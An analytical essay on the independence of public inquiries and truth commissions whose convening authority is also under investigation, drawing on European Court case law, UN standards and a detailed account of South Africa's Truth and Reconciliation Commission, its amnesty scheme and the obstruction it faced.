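# Independent investigation when the investigated party has a hand in the inquiry

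## What independence means when the investigated party sets up the inquiry

An independent investigation is an inquiry into a serious incident by people who are not under the control of anyone involved in it. Governments set up such inquiries after massacres, deaths in custody, air crashes and hospital scandals, and companies commission them after their own failures. Whoever creates the inquiry and sets its terms is the convening authority. Often it is also an investigated party, meaning a state, institution, company or person whose conduct the inquiry examines.

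The investigated party often has a hand in the inquiry for practical reasons. Only a state can give investigators compulsory powers, which let them summon witnesses, demand documents and search premises, with penalties for refusal. The army, ministry or firm under suspicion usually holds the files and employs the people who can explain them. An inquiry that cut every tie to the investigated party would often have no budget, no documents and no way to make witnesses testify. European human rights law even requires a state to investigate killings that its own agents may have committed. In *Jordan v United Kingdom* (2001), a case about a police shooting in Northern Ireland, the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities "must act of their own motion" once they learn of such a death, and cannot wait for relatives to complain or leave them to run the inquiry.

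An inquiry's independence depends less on whether the investigated party had a hand in it than on which decisions that party kept for itself and whether anyone could overrule them. The worst cases are what the University of Essex's *National Commissions of Inquiry* calls cosmetic inquiries.

### Types of inquiry, and how they differ from a trial

Priscilla Hayner's *Unspeakable Truths* (2nd ed., 2011) gives the usual definition of a truth commission. It is a temporary body that investigates a pattern of past events over a period of time, engages directly and broadly with the people affected, and aims to finish with a report. The state under review has authorised or empowered it, so the conflict of interest is part of the definition. Pablo de Greiff (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the promotion of truth, justice, reparation*, written as the UN's independent expert on the subject,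 counts over 40 countries that have used truth commissions since the 1980s, South Africa's being the most closely studied. He distinguishes them from the "unofficial" projects of civil society groups, such as the one that produced Brazil's *Nunca Mais*.

A public inquiry, called a commission of inquiry in some countries, is also temporary and official, but it investigates a particular event or failure, such as a fire, a shooting or a contaminated medicine.

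In an international fact-finding mission, an outside body appoints the investigators. Harwood (2018), in *Navigating between principle and pragmatism*, found that the UN had created most of the international inquiries into atrocities over the previous twenty-five years, and that its mandating bodies typically define the task in a single paragraph. For example, the Human Rights Council created the UN Commission of Inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory in May 2021 and left its President to choose the members (*Terms of Reference*, 2022). The state under review has no say over membership, but it may still control the border, the archives and uniformed witnesses, so such a mission tends to have more independence but less access.

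Technical bodies, many of them permanent, investigate the causes of accidents such as crashes and explosions. Under international civil aviation rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame.

A criminal trial decides whether a named person committed a defined offence, to a high standard of proof, and the court can punish. No inquiry of the types above can convict anyone, and most cannot order anything. Truth commissions typically recommend reparations and reforms that others must carry out. But de Greiff calls it a misperception that most truth commissions were substitutes for prosecution. Peru's commission built 47 cases for prosecutors. Chile's had no authority to attribute responsibility but still sent evidence of crimes to the courts.

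Independence is also more fragile in these inquiries than in courts. A judge works inside an established institution, usually with protected tenure. De Greiff describes a truth commission as outside any established institutional framework, with no political constituency or corps of experienced officials. Any protection its members have comes from its founding document, which the convening authority usually wrote.

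### Independence and impartiality

Independence is freedom from control by an investigated party, in law and in practice. Impartiality is the absence of bias in the people who decide. An investigator can have one without the other. A retired judge whom no minister can dismiss may have made up her mind about the police long before the inquiry. An army officer may weigh the evidence fairly but still lack independence, because his next promotion depends on the commander of the unit he is investigating.

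The Istanbul Protocol, the UN's manual on investigating torture, treats independence and impartiality as separate requirements, alongside competence. The copy in the National Human Rights Commission of Thailand's *ประมวลสรุปความรู้เกี่ยวกับพิธีสารอิสตันบูลและพิธีสารมินนิโซตา* requires members of an inquiry to be independent of "any institution, agency or person that may be the subject of the inquiry". Secure tenure, a ring-fenced budget and separate reporting lines protect independence, while the usual remedy for bias is recusal, the withdrawal of a member from a matter because of a real or apparent conflict of interest.

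Formal independence depends on who appoints, pays, promotes and can remove the investigators, while practical independence depends on what the investigators do. In *Jordan*, the European Court required "not only a lack of hierarchical or institutional connection but also a practical independence", a phrase it has repeated since. As an example of an investigation that lacked practical independence, it cited an earlier Turkish case in which a public prosecutor investigating the death of a girl during an alleged armed clash relied heavily on information from the gendarmes (military police) implicated in the incident.

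### The five points of control

An investigated party can keep control of an inquiry through the choice of members, the scope, the evidence, the published text and the follow-up.

De Greiff compares two ways of choosing commissioners. In Morocco, King Mohammed VI appointed them directly by royal decree. In Sierra Leone, Liberia and Timor-Leste, a panel drawn from groups such as victims' associations and religious bodies recommended candidates to an appointing authority. Consultation widens the pool, but panels may be tempted to pick people because they represent a faction, and some of those people have links to events the commission will examine. De Greiff found that neither method had prevented occasional questionable appointments, and he thought designers had spent too much effort on procedure and too little on criteria. He proposes one easily checked criterion that would exclude anyone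 who has belonged to or supported an organisation whose behaviour the commission might investigate.

The terms of reference fix what an inquiry may examine, for which period and by when. Argentina's commission of 1983 had nine months to examine seven years of disappearances. Kenya's, under an Act of 2008, had two years and a possible six-month extension to cover 44 years of massacres, torture, land-grabbing, grand corruption and the causes of ethnic tension. A narrow mandate can protect an investigated party by leaving out its worst conduct, and de Greiff warns that excluding clear patterns of violations, or important incidents, casts doubt on a commission's impartiality. He worries at least as much about broad mandates, because a commission that lacks the means to meet its objectives will predictably disappoint. He does not accuse governments of overloading commissions on purpose, but a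 government that wanted a commission to fail could give it a mandate as broad as Kenya's.

Investigators without compulsory powers depend on negotiated access, which is evidence supplied by agreement, on terms that the holder can refuse or withdraw. When events lie wholly or largely within the authorities' exclusive knowledge, as with a death in custody, the European Court of Human Rights applies strong presumptions against them, and the state may have to provide a convincing explanation. The Court declined to apply this presumption to the shooting in *Jordan*, which had civilian eyewitnesses. The presumption also operates in court after the event, so it doesn't give investigators access to the state's records.

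Independence depends partly on who controls the report's text, including who sees the draft, who may ask for cuts and who decides whether to publish it. Fairness calls for a right of reply, which lets a person or body facing criticism answer before publication, but it also gives an investigated party early sight of the findings and time to fight them. Access to the records behind the report matters too. According to de Greiff, the archive of Guatemala's truth commission is held in sealed containers at the UN in New York, and opening one before 2050 requires the Secretary-General's personal written authorisation.

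After a commission dissolves, the duty to act on its recommendations falls mainly on the government, which may be the party it investigated. Sierra Leone and Liberia tried to solve this by making the recommendations legally binding. In 2011 Liberia's Supreme Court struck down Liberia's provision for usurping the powers of other branches of government. De Greiff thinks making recommendations binding is a false short cut, and that governments act when civil society groups and foreign donors keep checking what they have done.

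### The European Court's test

The most developed legal test of independence comes from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights interprets it as requiring states to investigate killings effectively. This is a duty of means, so an investigation can satisfy it without finding a culprit.

In *Jordan*, an officer of the Royal Ulster Constabulary (RUC), then Northern Ireland's police force, shot Pearse Jordan, who was unarmed. Other RUC officers investigated, supervised by a separate police monitoring authority. The authority had to approve the lead investigator, and one of its members sat in on interviews with the officer who fired. The European Court of Human Rights found this supervision insufficient because the investigators and the officer under investigation all answered to the same Chief Constable, and connected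 officers had, for practical purposes, carried out the investigation themselves. The court reached this conclusion even though it found little wrong with the police work itself. The investigation started promptly and included the appropriate forensic examinations, and the court saw no sufficient evidence that anyone had intimidated witnesses.

Fourteen years later, *Mustafa Tunç and Fecire Tunç v Turkey* (2015) put more weight on conduct. Cihan Tunç, a young soldier serving with the gendarmerie, died of a gunshot wound at a guard post in February 2004. A military prosecutor concluded that it was an accident. The family appealed to a military court, where one of the three judges was a serving officer under military discipline. In 2013 a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that this judge's position alone made the investigation insufficiently independent. Dissenting judges argued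 for assessing the procedure as a whole. The Grand Chamber, which rehears important cases, then adopted much the same approach and reversed the finding by twelve votes to five.

The Grand Chamber's test requires investigators to be "sufficiently independent of the persons and structures whose responsibility is likely to be engaged", not absolutely independent, and judges assess this on the facts of each case. A weakness in formal independence calls for stricter scrutiny but is not decisive. The judges then look for ties between the investigators and the likely suspects, and for signs of bias in what the investigators did. The signs that the European Court of Human Rights listed include skipping necessary steps, giving excessive weight to suspects' statements, ignoring obvious lines of inquiry, and inertia. Finally, the judges ask whether, and how far, the defect damaged the investigation's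 ability to explain the death and lead to the punishment of those responsible.

The majority accepted that military prosecutors and judges were open to pressure, because commanders wrote appraisals that affected their promotion. But it found that the prosecutors and judges had no ties to the gendarmes concerned. The prosecutor had gone straight to the hospital, supervised the autopsy and ordered swabs from the hands of the soldier who last saw Tunç alive. The military court had at first sided with the family and ordered further investigation, including a reconstruction.

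The five dissenters read the same file and found the investigation poor. Nobody had questioned a private who accompanied Tunç to hospital or checked the rifle for fingerprints. The army had poured cement over the earthen floor of the guard post before the reconstruction. The record contained no trace of the bullet, which the dissenters suggested might be under the cement.

*Strasbourg's U-Turn on Independence as Part of an Effective Investigation* (2015) was quick to note the change of direction. The two judgments are closer than that title suggests, since *Jordan* involved a direct chain of command between investigator and suspect and *Tunç* did not. There is also a good case for the later test. Plenty of formally independent investigators do bad work, and, as the Court itself pointed out, a rule that disqualified every soldier or police technician would deprive investigators of people who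 know ballistics. The weakness of the test is that judges now infer independence largely from the quality of an investigation, which they have to assess from a file the investigators compiled, and that file may contain no trace of a step that nobody took.

One passage in *Tunç* limits how widely its result applies. The Court stressed that suspicion fell on a fellow conscript and that the circumstances did not cast suspicion on the security forces as an institution, the way a death in custody or during a police operation might. Truth commissions and many public inquiries exist because an institution is under suspicion, so *Jordan* is the closer guide for them.

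### The United Nations standards

*The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death* (2016) is guidance from the UN human rights office on investigating suspicious deaths and suspected enforced disappearances. According to Just Security's summary, investigations of killings by law enforcement must be free from undue influence arising from "institutional hierarchies and chains of command", and from outside interests such as political parties or powerful social groups. Inquiries into extrajudicial executions and torture must come under ordinary civilian courts. This is stricter than *Tunç*, since review by a military court would not have met the standard had his death been a suspected extrajudicial execution. The Protocol also describes itself as relevant to businesses, which have a responsibility to respect the right to life and to remedy abuses they cause. However,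 its practical guidance is for police, lawyers, forensic doctors and members of fact-finding bodies, and it offers little on how a company that appoints its own investigators can keep them independent.

The UN's updated principles on combating impunity (2005) cover commissions of inquiry, including truth commissions. Under them, a convening authority may not remove members during their term except for incapacity or unfit behaviour. Public consultation should shape the commission's terms of reference and membership as far as possible. The final report must be published in full, but the government need only undertake to give its recommendations due consideration. The European Court is less strict on publication. In *Jordan* it required "a sufficient element of public scrutiny" but declined to make publication of police reports automatic.

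All these texts object to an investigator who answers to the suspect. They differ over whether good conduct can make up for a lack of formal independence, and the European Court is the most willing to say it can. They give less guidance when the suspect is the authority that convened the inquiry. The *Tunç* test, which examines links between investigators and likely suspects, is fairly easy to apply when the suspect is a conscript, but much harder when it is the government that chose the commissioners and wrote their terms of reference. De Greiff recognized part of this gap in 2013, when he called for international guidelines on incompatibilities and conflicts of interest for members of truth commissions.

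## How the South African truth commission was designed

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission came out of a negotiated transition in which neither side had defeated the other. The National Party, which had governed since 1948 and built apartheid, still controlled the police, the army and the intelligence services while it negotiated with the African National Congress (ANC), the largest liberation movement. After the ANC won the election of April 1994, the two parties shared a government of national unity, in which F. W. de Klerk, the last apartheid president, served as a deputy to President Nelson Mandela.

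Both parties had reason to fear an inquiry. The security forces had tortured and killed the government's opponents for decades. The ANC had mistreated prisoners and detainees in exile, and it had already convened two inquiries into itself, the Skweyiya Commission in 1992 and the Motsuenyane Commission in 1993. Hayner counts both as truth commissions in *Past Truths, Present Dangers*. So a coalition of the investigated parties convened the South African commission. That probably gave some protection against a whitewash, since each party wanted the other's crimes exposed. But the parties could also agree not to pursue each other's crimes, most obviously through a general amnesty.

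The interim constitution of 1993, which the parties negotiated before the election, promised that amnesty "shall be granted" for offences with political objectives, but left Parliament to choose the cut-off date and the procedure. Parliament couldn't refuse amnesty altogether, but it could attach conditions. According to Hayner, the people who drafted the law had studied Latin America, where many governments had awarded blanket amnesties and most truth commissions had failed to get perpetrators to cooperate. They decided to make each perpetrator apply individually and provide information in exchange for amnesty.

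### The 1995 Act

Mandela signed the *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act, 1995* (Equipo Nizkor's edition) on 19 July 1995. It required the commission to establish "as complete a picture as possible" of gross violations of human rights since 1 March 1960, defined as killing, abduction, torture and severe ill-treatment arising from the political conflict. This definition covered violations by both the state and the liberation movements, but mostly excluded apartheid's ordinary laws and practices, such as the pass laws and forced removals, except as background. The commission also had to identify the people and organisations responsible and determine whether anyone had destroyed evidence to hide violations.

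Section 36, the independence clause, required the commission and its staff to "function without political or other bias or interference" and to be separate from any party or government. Officials on loan from state departments answered only to the commission. A commissioner with a personal or financial interest in a matter had to declare it and leave the meeting while the others decided whether to exclude him or her. If a commissioner concealed an interest, the others had to review the affected proceedings without that person and could set them aside.

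Other sections of the Act helped enforce the clause. The President could remove a commissioner only for misbehaviour, incapacity or incompetence, and only after a joint committee of Parliament had confirmed the ground and both houses had requested the removal. Commissioners earned at least as much as a Supreme Court judge. Improperly influencing the commission was a crime. The President had two months after receiving the final report to lay it before Parliament, and the Act gave him no power to edit it.

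The government kept control of the commission's money. Parliament granted its budget, the Ministers of Justice and Finance had to approve its estimates, and both ministers had a say in staff pay. The commission also had to consult the Minister of Justice about investigations abroad, and it needed a foreign state's permission to gather evidence there. These restrictions on foreign work seriously limited the inquiry, because the security forces it was investigating had operated across southern Africa.

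### Choosing the commissioners

The Act had detailed rules for removing commissioners but few for choosing them. The President was to appoint between 11 and 17 impartial people without a high political profile, "in consultation with the Cabinet". The Act did not provide for a selection panel, public interviews or a shortlist.

On the day Mandela signed the Act, Amnesty International (1995) joined South African organisations in asking the government to publish the names of nominees to the commission and question candidates in public, pointing out that the law obliged the President to consult only his Cabinet. In 1995 that Cabinet included National Party ministers, and The Independent reported that many people believed the commission's investigations could reveal information that would force De Klerk to resign.

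Mandela largely gave the groups what they wanted. On 15 September 1995 he appointed a selection panel under Professor Nicholas Haysom, his own legal adviser. The panel's statement, *Short List of Truth and Reconciliation Commission* (Department of Justice, 1995), names the other seven members. Three were politicians from the ANC, the National Party and the Freedom Front, a right-wing Afrikaner party. Four came from the South African Council of Churches, the Methodist Church, Lawyers for Human Rights, and NEDLAC, a forum for government, business and unions. Nobody represented the Inkatha Freedom Party, the Zulu nationalist party whose supporters had fought the ANC's in KwaZulu-Natal.

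The public sent in 299 nominations. The panel cut these to 160, then chose 46 people to interview. It published their names on 3 November and gave the public about a week to comment. In the SA Communication Service's *List of Persons to Be Interviewed by Selection Panel* (1995), the panel said it had weighed each candidate's track record, gender, race, profession and region, but admitted that the list still reflected some of the bias in the original nominations. It interviewed candidates over five days in Cape Town, Durban and Johannesburg. The panel reported inviting 49 people, one of whom withdrew, while the Cabinet later gave the number as 46.

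On 20 November the panel sent Mandela 25 names. It told him that KwaZulu-Natal, where political violence continued, might be poorly represented, and asked him to consider one or more additional candidates from there.

Mandela chose 17 commissioners, 15 of them from the shortlist. The Office of the President's *Cabinet Meeting* (1995) identifies the other two as the Reverend Khoza Mgojo and Advocate Denzil Potgieter. The stated reason for adding them was to increase the commission's "resonance" across the divisions of South African society. Mgojo was a church leader from KwaZulu-Natal, so his appointment met the panel's request. Potgieter's is harder to explain. Neither man was on the published interview list, and Potgieter was the official the panel had named to receive public comments on the candidates. The public had no chance to question him, though he may well have been a good choice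 and later became vice-chairperson of the Amnesty Committee.

Archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired the commission, and Alex Boraine was his deputy. According to the Apartheid Museum's *Unfinished business. Tutu truth and reconciliation*, the members included two former apartheid politicians, human rights lawyers, clergy and medical professionals. De Greiff later proposed barring anyone who had belonged to or supported an organisation under investigation, a rule that would have excluded the two politicians. South Africa balanced the members' political backgrounds, which made the commission harder to dismiss as an ANC project but gave it members with ties to the parties it was investigating.

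Mandela chose to make the selection of commissioners more open than the law required. A less scrupulous president could have picked all 17 in private under the same Act.

### Three committees

The commission had three committees. The Committee on Human Rights Violations recorded victims' accounts, held inquiries and made findings about who had suffered and who was responsible. The Committee on Reparation and Rehabilitation recommended help for victims, and the President and Parliament could accept or change its recommendations. The Committee on Amnesty decided applications from perpetrators.

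The Amnesty Committee was nominally part of the commission but made its decisions independently. The commission could review what the other two committees did, but the Act barred it from reviewing any amnesty decision or the way the committee reached it. The committee's chair had to be a serving or retired judge, and the President appointed its members, consulting the commission about some of them. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*, Mandela chose three judges, Hassen Mall, Andrew Wilson and Bernard Ngoepe, and after consulting the commission he added two commissioners, Sisi Khampepe and Chris de Jager. The committee grew to eleven members in June 1997 and nineteen that December, all of them lawyers.

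There was a good reason to separate the amnesty committee from the rest of the commission. The commission listened to victims every day and was supposed to treat them with compassion, so a former policeman could reasonably doubt that it would judge his application fairly. He had more reason to trust judges. But the separation also meant that the commission depended on the amnesty process for much of its evidence and couldn't correct the committee's mistakes. The committee didn't defend its approach in the final report, because it regarded its work as judicial and held that commenting on its own decisions would be a gross irregularity. Readers therefore had only its published decisions to go by, and many of those did little more than describe the crime and declare that the applicant had met the requirements.

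### Powers and the right of reply

The commission could summon any person, demand any document or object and inspect any place. With a warrant from a judge or magistrate, it could search premises and seize material. It could search without a warrant anywhere except a private home, if it reasonably believed that a court would grant one and that waiting for it would defeat the purpose of the search. Ignoring a summons, lying to the commission or destroying evidence was punishable by up to two years in prison. Hayner notes that the Latin American commissions had worked in private, whereas in South Africa hearings were public unless the commission found that openness would harm someone or go against the interests of justice.

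Witnesses could not refuse to answer on the grounds that they would incriminate themselves. Before forcing an answer, the commission had to consult the attorney-general, the chief prosecutor for the region, and satisfy itself that the question was necessary and justifiable. Prosecutors could not use the answer, or any evidence it led them to, against the witness except on a charge of lying. Compulsion was the weaker of the Act's two ways of getting a confession, because it worked only on witnesses the commission had already identified and on matters it already knew enough to ask about.

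People implicated by the evidence had a right of reply. If the commission was considering a decision that could harm someone, it had to let that person make written representations or testify. The Amnesty Committee had to notify victims and implicated people before a hearing, and both could attend and bring evidence. These rules were fair, and they gave former officers grounds for taking the commission to court.

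### Amnesty in exchange for evidence

An applicant for amnesty had to meet two main conditions, besides filing the application properly and on time. The crime had to be an act "associated with a political objective", and the applicant had to disclose all the relevant facts. The Act did not require remorse or an apology. If the application met the conditions, the committee had to grant amnesty.

The political test covered members and supporters of political organisations, and state employees acting within their duties or reasonably believing that they were. The committee considered the applicant's motive, the circumstances, the gravity of the act, its target, whether the applicant had followed orders, and whether the act was proportionate to the political aim. Acts committed for personal gain or out of spite did not qualify, although paid informers could still qualify. The cut-off date was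 originally 6 December 1993, but an amendment to the interim constitution moved it to 10 May 1994, the day of Mandela's inauguration.

Applicants used a standard form to give details of what they did, the victims, the political purpose, any benefit they received and whether someone had ordered the crime. The committee refused anyone who lied on a material point. If an application involved a gross violation, the committee had to hold a hearing unless it rejected the application on paper. Successful applicants escaped prosecution and civil claims, and the commission published their names in the official Gazette. On publication, any sentence they were already serving for the crime lapsed, and they went free at once.

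The amnesty scheme depended on guilty people deciding that they were better off applying. Applicants who confessed faced public exposure and the anger of former colleagues, and they could still be refused amnesty. Staying silent was risky only if prosecutors were likely to bring a case and win it, so a guilty officer who thought prosecution unlikely had little to gain by applying, however generous the terms.

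Amnesty for one person did not protect anyone else. Once a commander described a killing and named the men who had taken part, each of them was in more danger and had a reason to apply as well. A few convincing prosecutions of people who knew a great deal might therefore be enough to bring in others, even if the state lacked a strong case against everyone.

### The victims' challenge

The Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO), a black consciousness movement, applied directly to the Constitutional Court with relatives of people killed by the apartheid state's agents, including Steve Biko's widow. They asked it to strike down section 20(7), the part of the Act that ended criminal and civil liability for anyone granted amnesty. Once a killer received amnesty, his victim's family could sue neither him nor the state that employed him, even though they had not agreed to this.

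The Constitutional Court upheld the section on 25 July 1996 in *Azanian Peoples Organization (AZAPO) and Others v President of the Republic*. Deputy President Ismail Mahomed wrote the majority judgment, and Judge John Didcott wrote separately. The court accepted that amnesty took away the families' right to bring their claims to court, but the interim constitution had authorised amnesty. Mahomed reasoned that perpetrators were much more likely to reveal the truth if doing so spared them punishment. According to the Apartheid Museum's summary, the court also held that the peaceful settlement might never have happened without provision for amnesty.

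The argument from the settlement is about what the old government would have accepted in 1993, and that argument would have supported a blanket amnesty just as well. The argument from truth justifies making amnesty conditional, but it holds only if perpetrators come forward and tell the truth. The majority also stressed the state's duty to provide reparation, which the Truth and Reconciliation Commission later cited when it argued that the government owed victims compensation. But the Act left the amount and timing to Parliament, so victims had to wait for a political decision, while a perpetrator's immunity took effect once the committee granted it.

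Families kept the right to oppose an amnesty application at the hearing. The Biko family did so, and the committee refused amnesty to the policemen who had applied for it over Steve Biko's death.

### Who applied

The committee had received 197 applications by the end of April 1996, when five members and four staff were handling them. By the end of September 1997 it had received more than 7,000, covering more than 14,000 incidents.

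*Truth Commission*, a summary by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), gives the figures that most accounts use: 7,112 applications, of which the committee granted 849 and refused 5,392. The other 871 are counted as neither granted nor refused. The commission itself counted 7,127 applications.

The committee's grant rate of 12 per cent mostly reflects who applied rather than how severe the committee was. Near one of the application deadlines, the Mail & Guardian reported that perhaps 3,000 applications had come from convicts whose only way out of prison was to tell all. Many had committed ordinary crimes, and the committee rejected them on their written applications. The timing of the decisions also supports this explanation. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Amnesty*, part of a University of Notre Dame database of peace agreements, records 568 grants and 5,287 refusals by December 1999.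 Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 281 grants and 105 refusals in the last year and a half, after the committee had dealt with most of the easy refusals. The counts come from different sources, so the ratio is rough, but an applicant with a real political case seems to have had a fair chance. For example, the committee granted amnesty to 60 of the 109 applicants linked to Inkatha.

Which perpetrators came forward is a better measure of what the commission learned than the number of amnesties granted, and the police and the army differed sharply in this respect.

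| Last served, at the time of the offence, in | Applicants |
|---|---|
| South African Police | 256 |
| South African Defence Force | 31 |
| Police, then Defence Force | 2 |
| Department of Prisons | 2 |
| Cabinet (the Minister of Law and Order) | 1 |
| National Intelligence Service | 0 |
| Unknown | 2 |

These figures come from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, whose stated total of 293 is one fewer than the sum of its categories. They exclude people whose applications failed at the outset. Of the police applicants, 229 belonged to the Security Branch, which had dealt with political opponents. The army had committed many of its violations in neighbouring countries, yet only five of its 31 applicants asked for amnesty for acts abroad. The intelligence service maintained that it had no operational role and so had nothing to confess.

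The difference corresponds quite closely to the threat of prosecution. Eugene de Kock had commanded the police unit at Vlakplaas, a farm where a death squad was based. In October 1996 a court sentenced him to two life terms plus 212 years on 89 charges. He applied for amnesty early, and many men who had worked with him followed. Applicants in De Kock's cases made up 48 per cent of all Security Branch applicants, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission had "no doubt" that it would have received far fewer applications without his prosecution. In the Eastern Cape, Security Branch officers applied after the attorney-general investigated the killing of four activists known as the Cradock Four. Civil suits were a further threat. Older indemnity laws protected police who had put down unrest, but they did not cover secret operations.

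The army faced a weaker threat of prosecution than the police, whom prosecutors had shown they could convict. In their most important case against the army, prosecutors tried General Magnus Malan, a former head of the Defence Force and later defence minister, and other officers in 1996 over a 1987 massacre at KwaMakhutha, in which gunmen killed 13 people, mostly women and children. The court acquitted Malan in October 1996, the month De Kock was sentenced and two months before the original deadline for amnesty applications. Soldiers could therefore take the acquittal into account when deciding whether to apply.

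The acquittal was not the only likely reason for the army's silence. Former generals advised their men not to apply for amnesty for acts abroad. They argued, correctly, that a South African amnesty could not stop a foreign state from prosecuting, so confessing to a raid in a neighbouring country might expose a soldier to prosecution there. The new defence force also routed applications through a "nodal point", an office run entirely by members of the old force, and the commission got a strong impression that this office acted as a gatekeeper. The police had no such barrier. Their former commissioner, General Johan van der Merwe, told Security Branch men that the generals would back them for authorised actions. All of these influences would have made soldiers less likely than police to apply, and their effects can't be separated using the available figures.

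The applications from members of the Civil Cooperation Bureau, a covert army unit, are better evidence that applicants were calculating. The members had operated widely inside and outside South Africa, but their applications covered only a handful of incidents in the Western Cape. The commission concluded that applicants like these had left out incidents they thought nobody was seriously investigating. People who applied to clear their consciences would presumably have confessed to more.

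Some applicants had motives other than fear of prosecution. ANC members and supporters submitted fewer than a thousand applications, but more than any other political group, and some said they had applied out of loyalty, because the idea of a truth commission had come from their own movement. Loyalty was a weaker incentive to give details than fear of prosecution. In *National Overview*, a chapter of its report, the commission complained that applications from ANC members, some of them senior officials by then, were often less detailed than those from the police. The ANC's leaders had accepted collective responsibility, which left it unclear who had done what.

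The commission admitted that much of its success in uncovering the truth came from security policemen who had applied for amnesty. But most were what it called "triggerpullers", and the politicians they had worked for gave them little support. About half of the security force applications concerned the years 1985 to 1989, and none concerned the 1960s. The commission gave Mandela its report in October 1998, before the amnesty committee had heard most of the security force applications, and it said that this limited what it could establish about who had planned and authorised the violations.

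## Interference and legal challenges during the South African commission

Before the commission existed, the outgoing government destroyed many documents that might have shown who planned and authorised the violations when amnesty applicants would not say. Once the commission began work, people under investigation refused to testify, tried to stop witnesses from naming them and went to court over the text of the report. Some of this was obstruction, some was fair complaint about procedure, and a few litigants were doing both.

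### The destroyed records

South Africa's Archives Act of 1962 made it a crime to destroy state records without authority, but exempted documents that "from their nature" called for other treatment. In December 1991 government lawyers advised that sensitive documents fell under this exemption, and the security agencies made full use of it. In March 1992 police head office told Security Branch offices to destroy all their operational records, including microfilm, computer data and any paperwork about the records themselves. The order seems to have gone out by word of mouth, and the commission never traced exactly who gave it.

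In *The Destruction of Records*, a chapter of its report, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the headquarters of the National Intelligence Service destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm in six to eight months of 1993, partly in a steelworks furnace in Pretoria. That June, De Klerk's Cabinet approved guidelines that let heads of department destroy "state sensitive" records. Officials had included an assurance in the guidelines that nobody was trying to avoid political embarrassment or obstruct justice. But in 1992, the intelligence service's managers had told staff to treat as sensitive anything that could embarrass the service, the government or a public figure.

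Brian Currin of Lawyers for Human Rights took the government to court in September 1993. The government agreed to stop exempting records from the Archives Act merely because they were classified, but the destruction of records continued. Late that year the president's office asked lawyers whether ministers could keep certain records after the election, partly to "keep this information out of the hands of future co-governors", in the words of a draft memorandum. The lawyers said no, and the Cabinet's minutes survived.

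The commission held the Cabinet culpable for the destruction of state records from 1993 onwards, and thought this loss had probably damaged its investigations more than anything else. It also criticised the liberation movements for failing to raise the matter in the negotiations. The new government's intelligence agency went on destroying files from the former homelands, the territories apartheid had set aside for black South Africans, until November 1996, in defiance of two official moratoria. The commission's own inquiry covered little beyond state records. The liberation movements' papers were scattered across many countries, and the commission considered them beyond its capacity, so it made no comparable check on the ANC.

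Destroying the documents controlled access to evidence before an inquiry existed to demand it, and no statutory power could recover them. But many of the army's files still existed. To examine each agency's records, the commission generally formed a joint team from its own staff, the Human Rights Commission, the National Archives and the agency itself. The police cooperated and supplied twelve investigators. The commission began trying to set up the army team in June 1997 but could not do so until December, and the team finished in March 1998.

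The commission said that "perceived legal restrictions" had kept its researchers from searching the military files systematically. Tutu, Boraine and two defence ministers had to intervene. The team eventually located more than 800 boxes of Military Intelligence files, and spot checks suggested that many documents on cross-border operations had survived. The commission admitted that it had not adequately examined these archives. Since few soldiers had applied for amnesty for acts abroad, the files were probably the best evidence left on the army's raids. Whether officers stalled on purpose or misunderstood the law, the delay helped them because the commission had a closing date.

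### The right to notice

Siphiwe Mthimkulu was a political activist in the Eastern Cape. In 1981, after the police released him from detention, he fell ill with thallium poisoning. In 1982, while still recovering, he left home for a hospital check-up and disappeared. Police captain Dirk Coetzee alleged in 1990 that two other officers, Jan du Preez and Nick van Rensburg, had killed him.

Mthimkulu's mother was due to testify in East London in April 1996, at one of the commission's first hearings. Two days before the hearing opened, the commission told Du Preez and Van Rensburg by letter that an unnamed witness would connect them with the poisoning and disappearance of an unnamed person. Staff had kept the letter vague because they feared for the witness's safety. The two men went to court, where the commission conceded that it had given them too little notice and detail. A judge ruled for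 them, but a full bench then ruled for the commission.

In February 1997 the Appellate Division ruled for the two men. In *Du Preez and Van Rensburg v Truth and Reconciliation Commission* (1997), Chief Justice Michael Corbett held that fairness required reasonable notice of a hearing and enough detail for accused people to understand the allegations. They or their lawyers could then attend, watch the witness and rebut the evidence, and the commission might have to allow immediate cross-examination. By then both men had applied for amnesty for Mthimkulu's murder, as the Mail & Guardian reported in *Corbett's off-key swansong* (1997).

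*Legal Challenges*, another chapter of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's report, describes the difficulties the ruling caused. The commission began sending notices and supporting documents 21 clear days before a hearing, and hired more staff to trace people who had often left their old jobs. Alleged perpetrators demanded to speak at the same hearings as victims and to cross-examine them, which traumatised many witnesses. The audience at one hearing was visibly upset to learn that a court order prevented the Mthimkulu family from testifying. Gideon Nieuwoudt, another Security Branch officer, obtained an agreement that witnesses would not implicate him without notice. When witnesses started calling him "Mr X", he went back to court, and the commission agreed to pay his costs. He later applied for amnesty for killing Mthimkulu too.

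Corbett's decision was defensible even though the people who benefited from it were confessing to murder. Two days' warning of an anonymous accusation does not give someone a fair chance to answer it, and a public hearing can ruin an innocent person's reputation long before any report appears. The full bench had proposed a less disruptive rule that let accused people reply after the hearing but before the commission made a finding. That rule would have protected victims better, but the accused could not have answered on the day the newspapers reported the allegation.

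The commission also blamed the ruling for forcing it to show people its draft findings before publication. This complaint was less convincing, because the Act already gave people a chance to respond before an adverse decision, and even the full bench had said that the commission should give them its information at that stage. The ruling made hearings harder to run, but the later disputes over the draft report would probably have happened without it.

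### Complaints of bias

On 14 May 1997 De Klerk testified before the commission. Tutu and Boraine criticised his evidence at a press conference the next day. The National Party asked the High Court to censure Tutu and remove Boraine, relying on the independence clause in the Act. In September Tutu and Boraine apologised personally and the party withdrew its case.

The party had a good point about the press conference, because leaders of an inquiry who publicly criticise a witness while still gathering evidence give that witness reason to doubt their impartiality. But the request to remove Boraine went much further, because a court order would have given a party under investigation a way around the Act's safeguards against removing commissioners.

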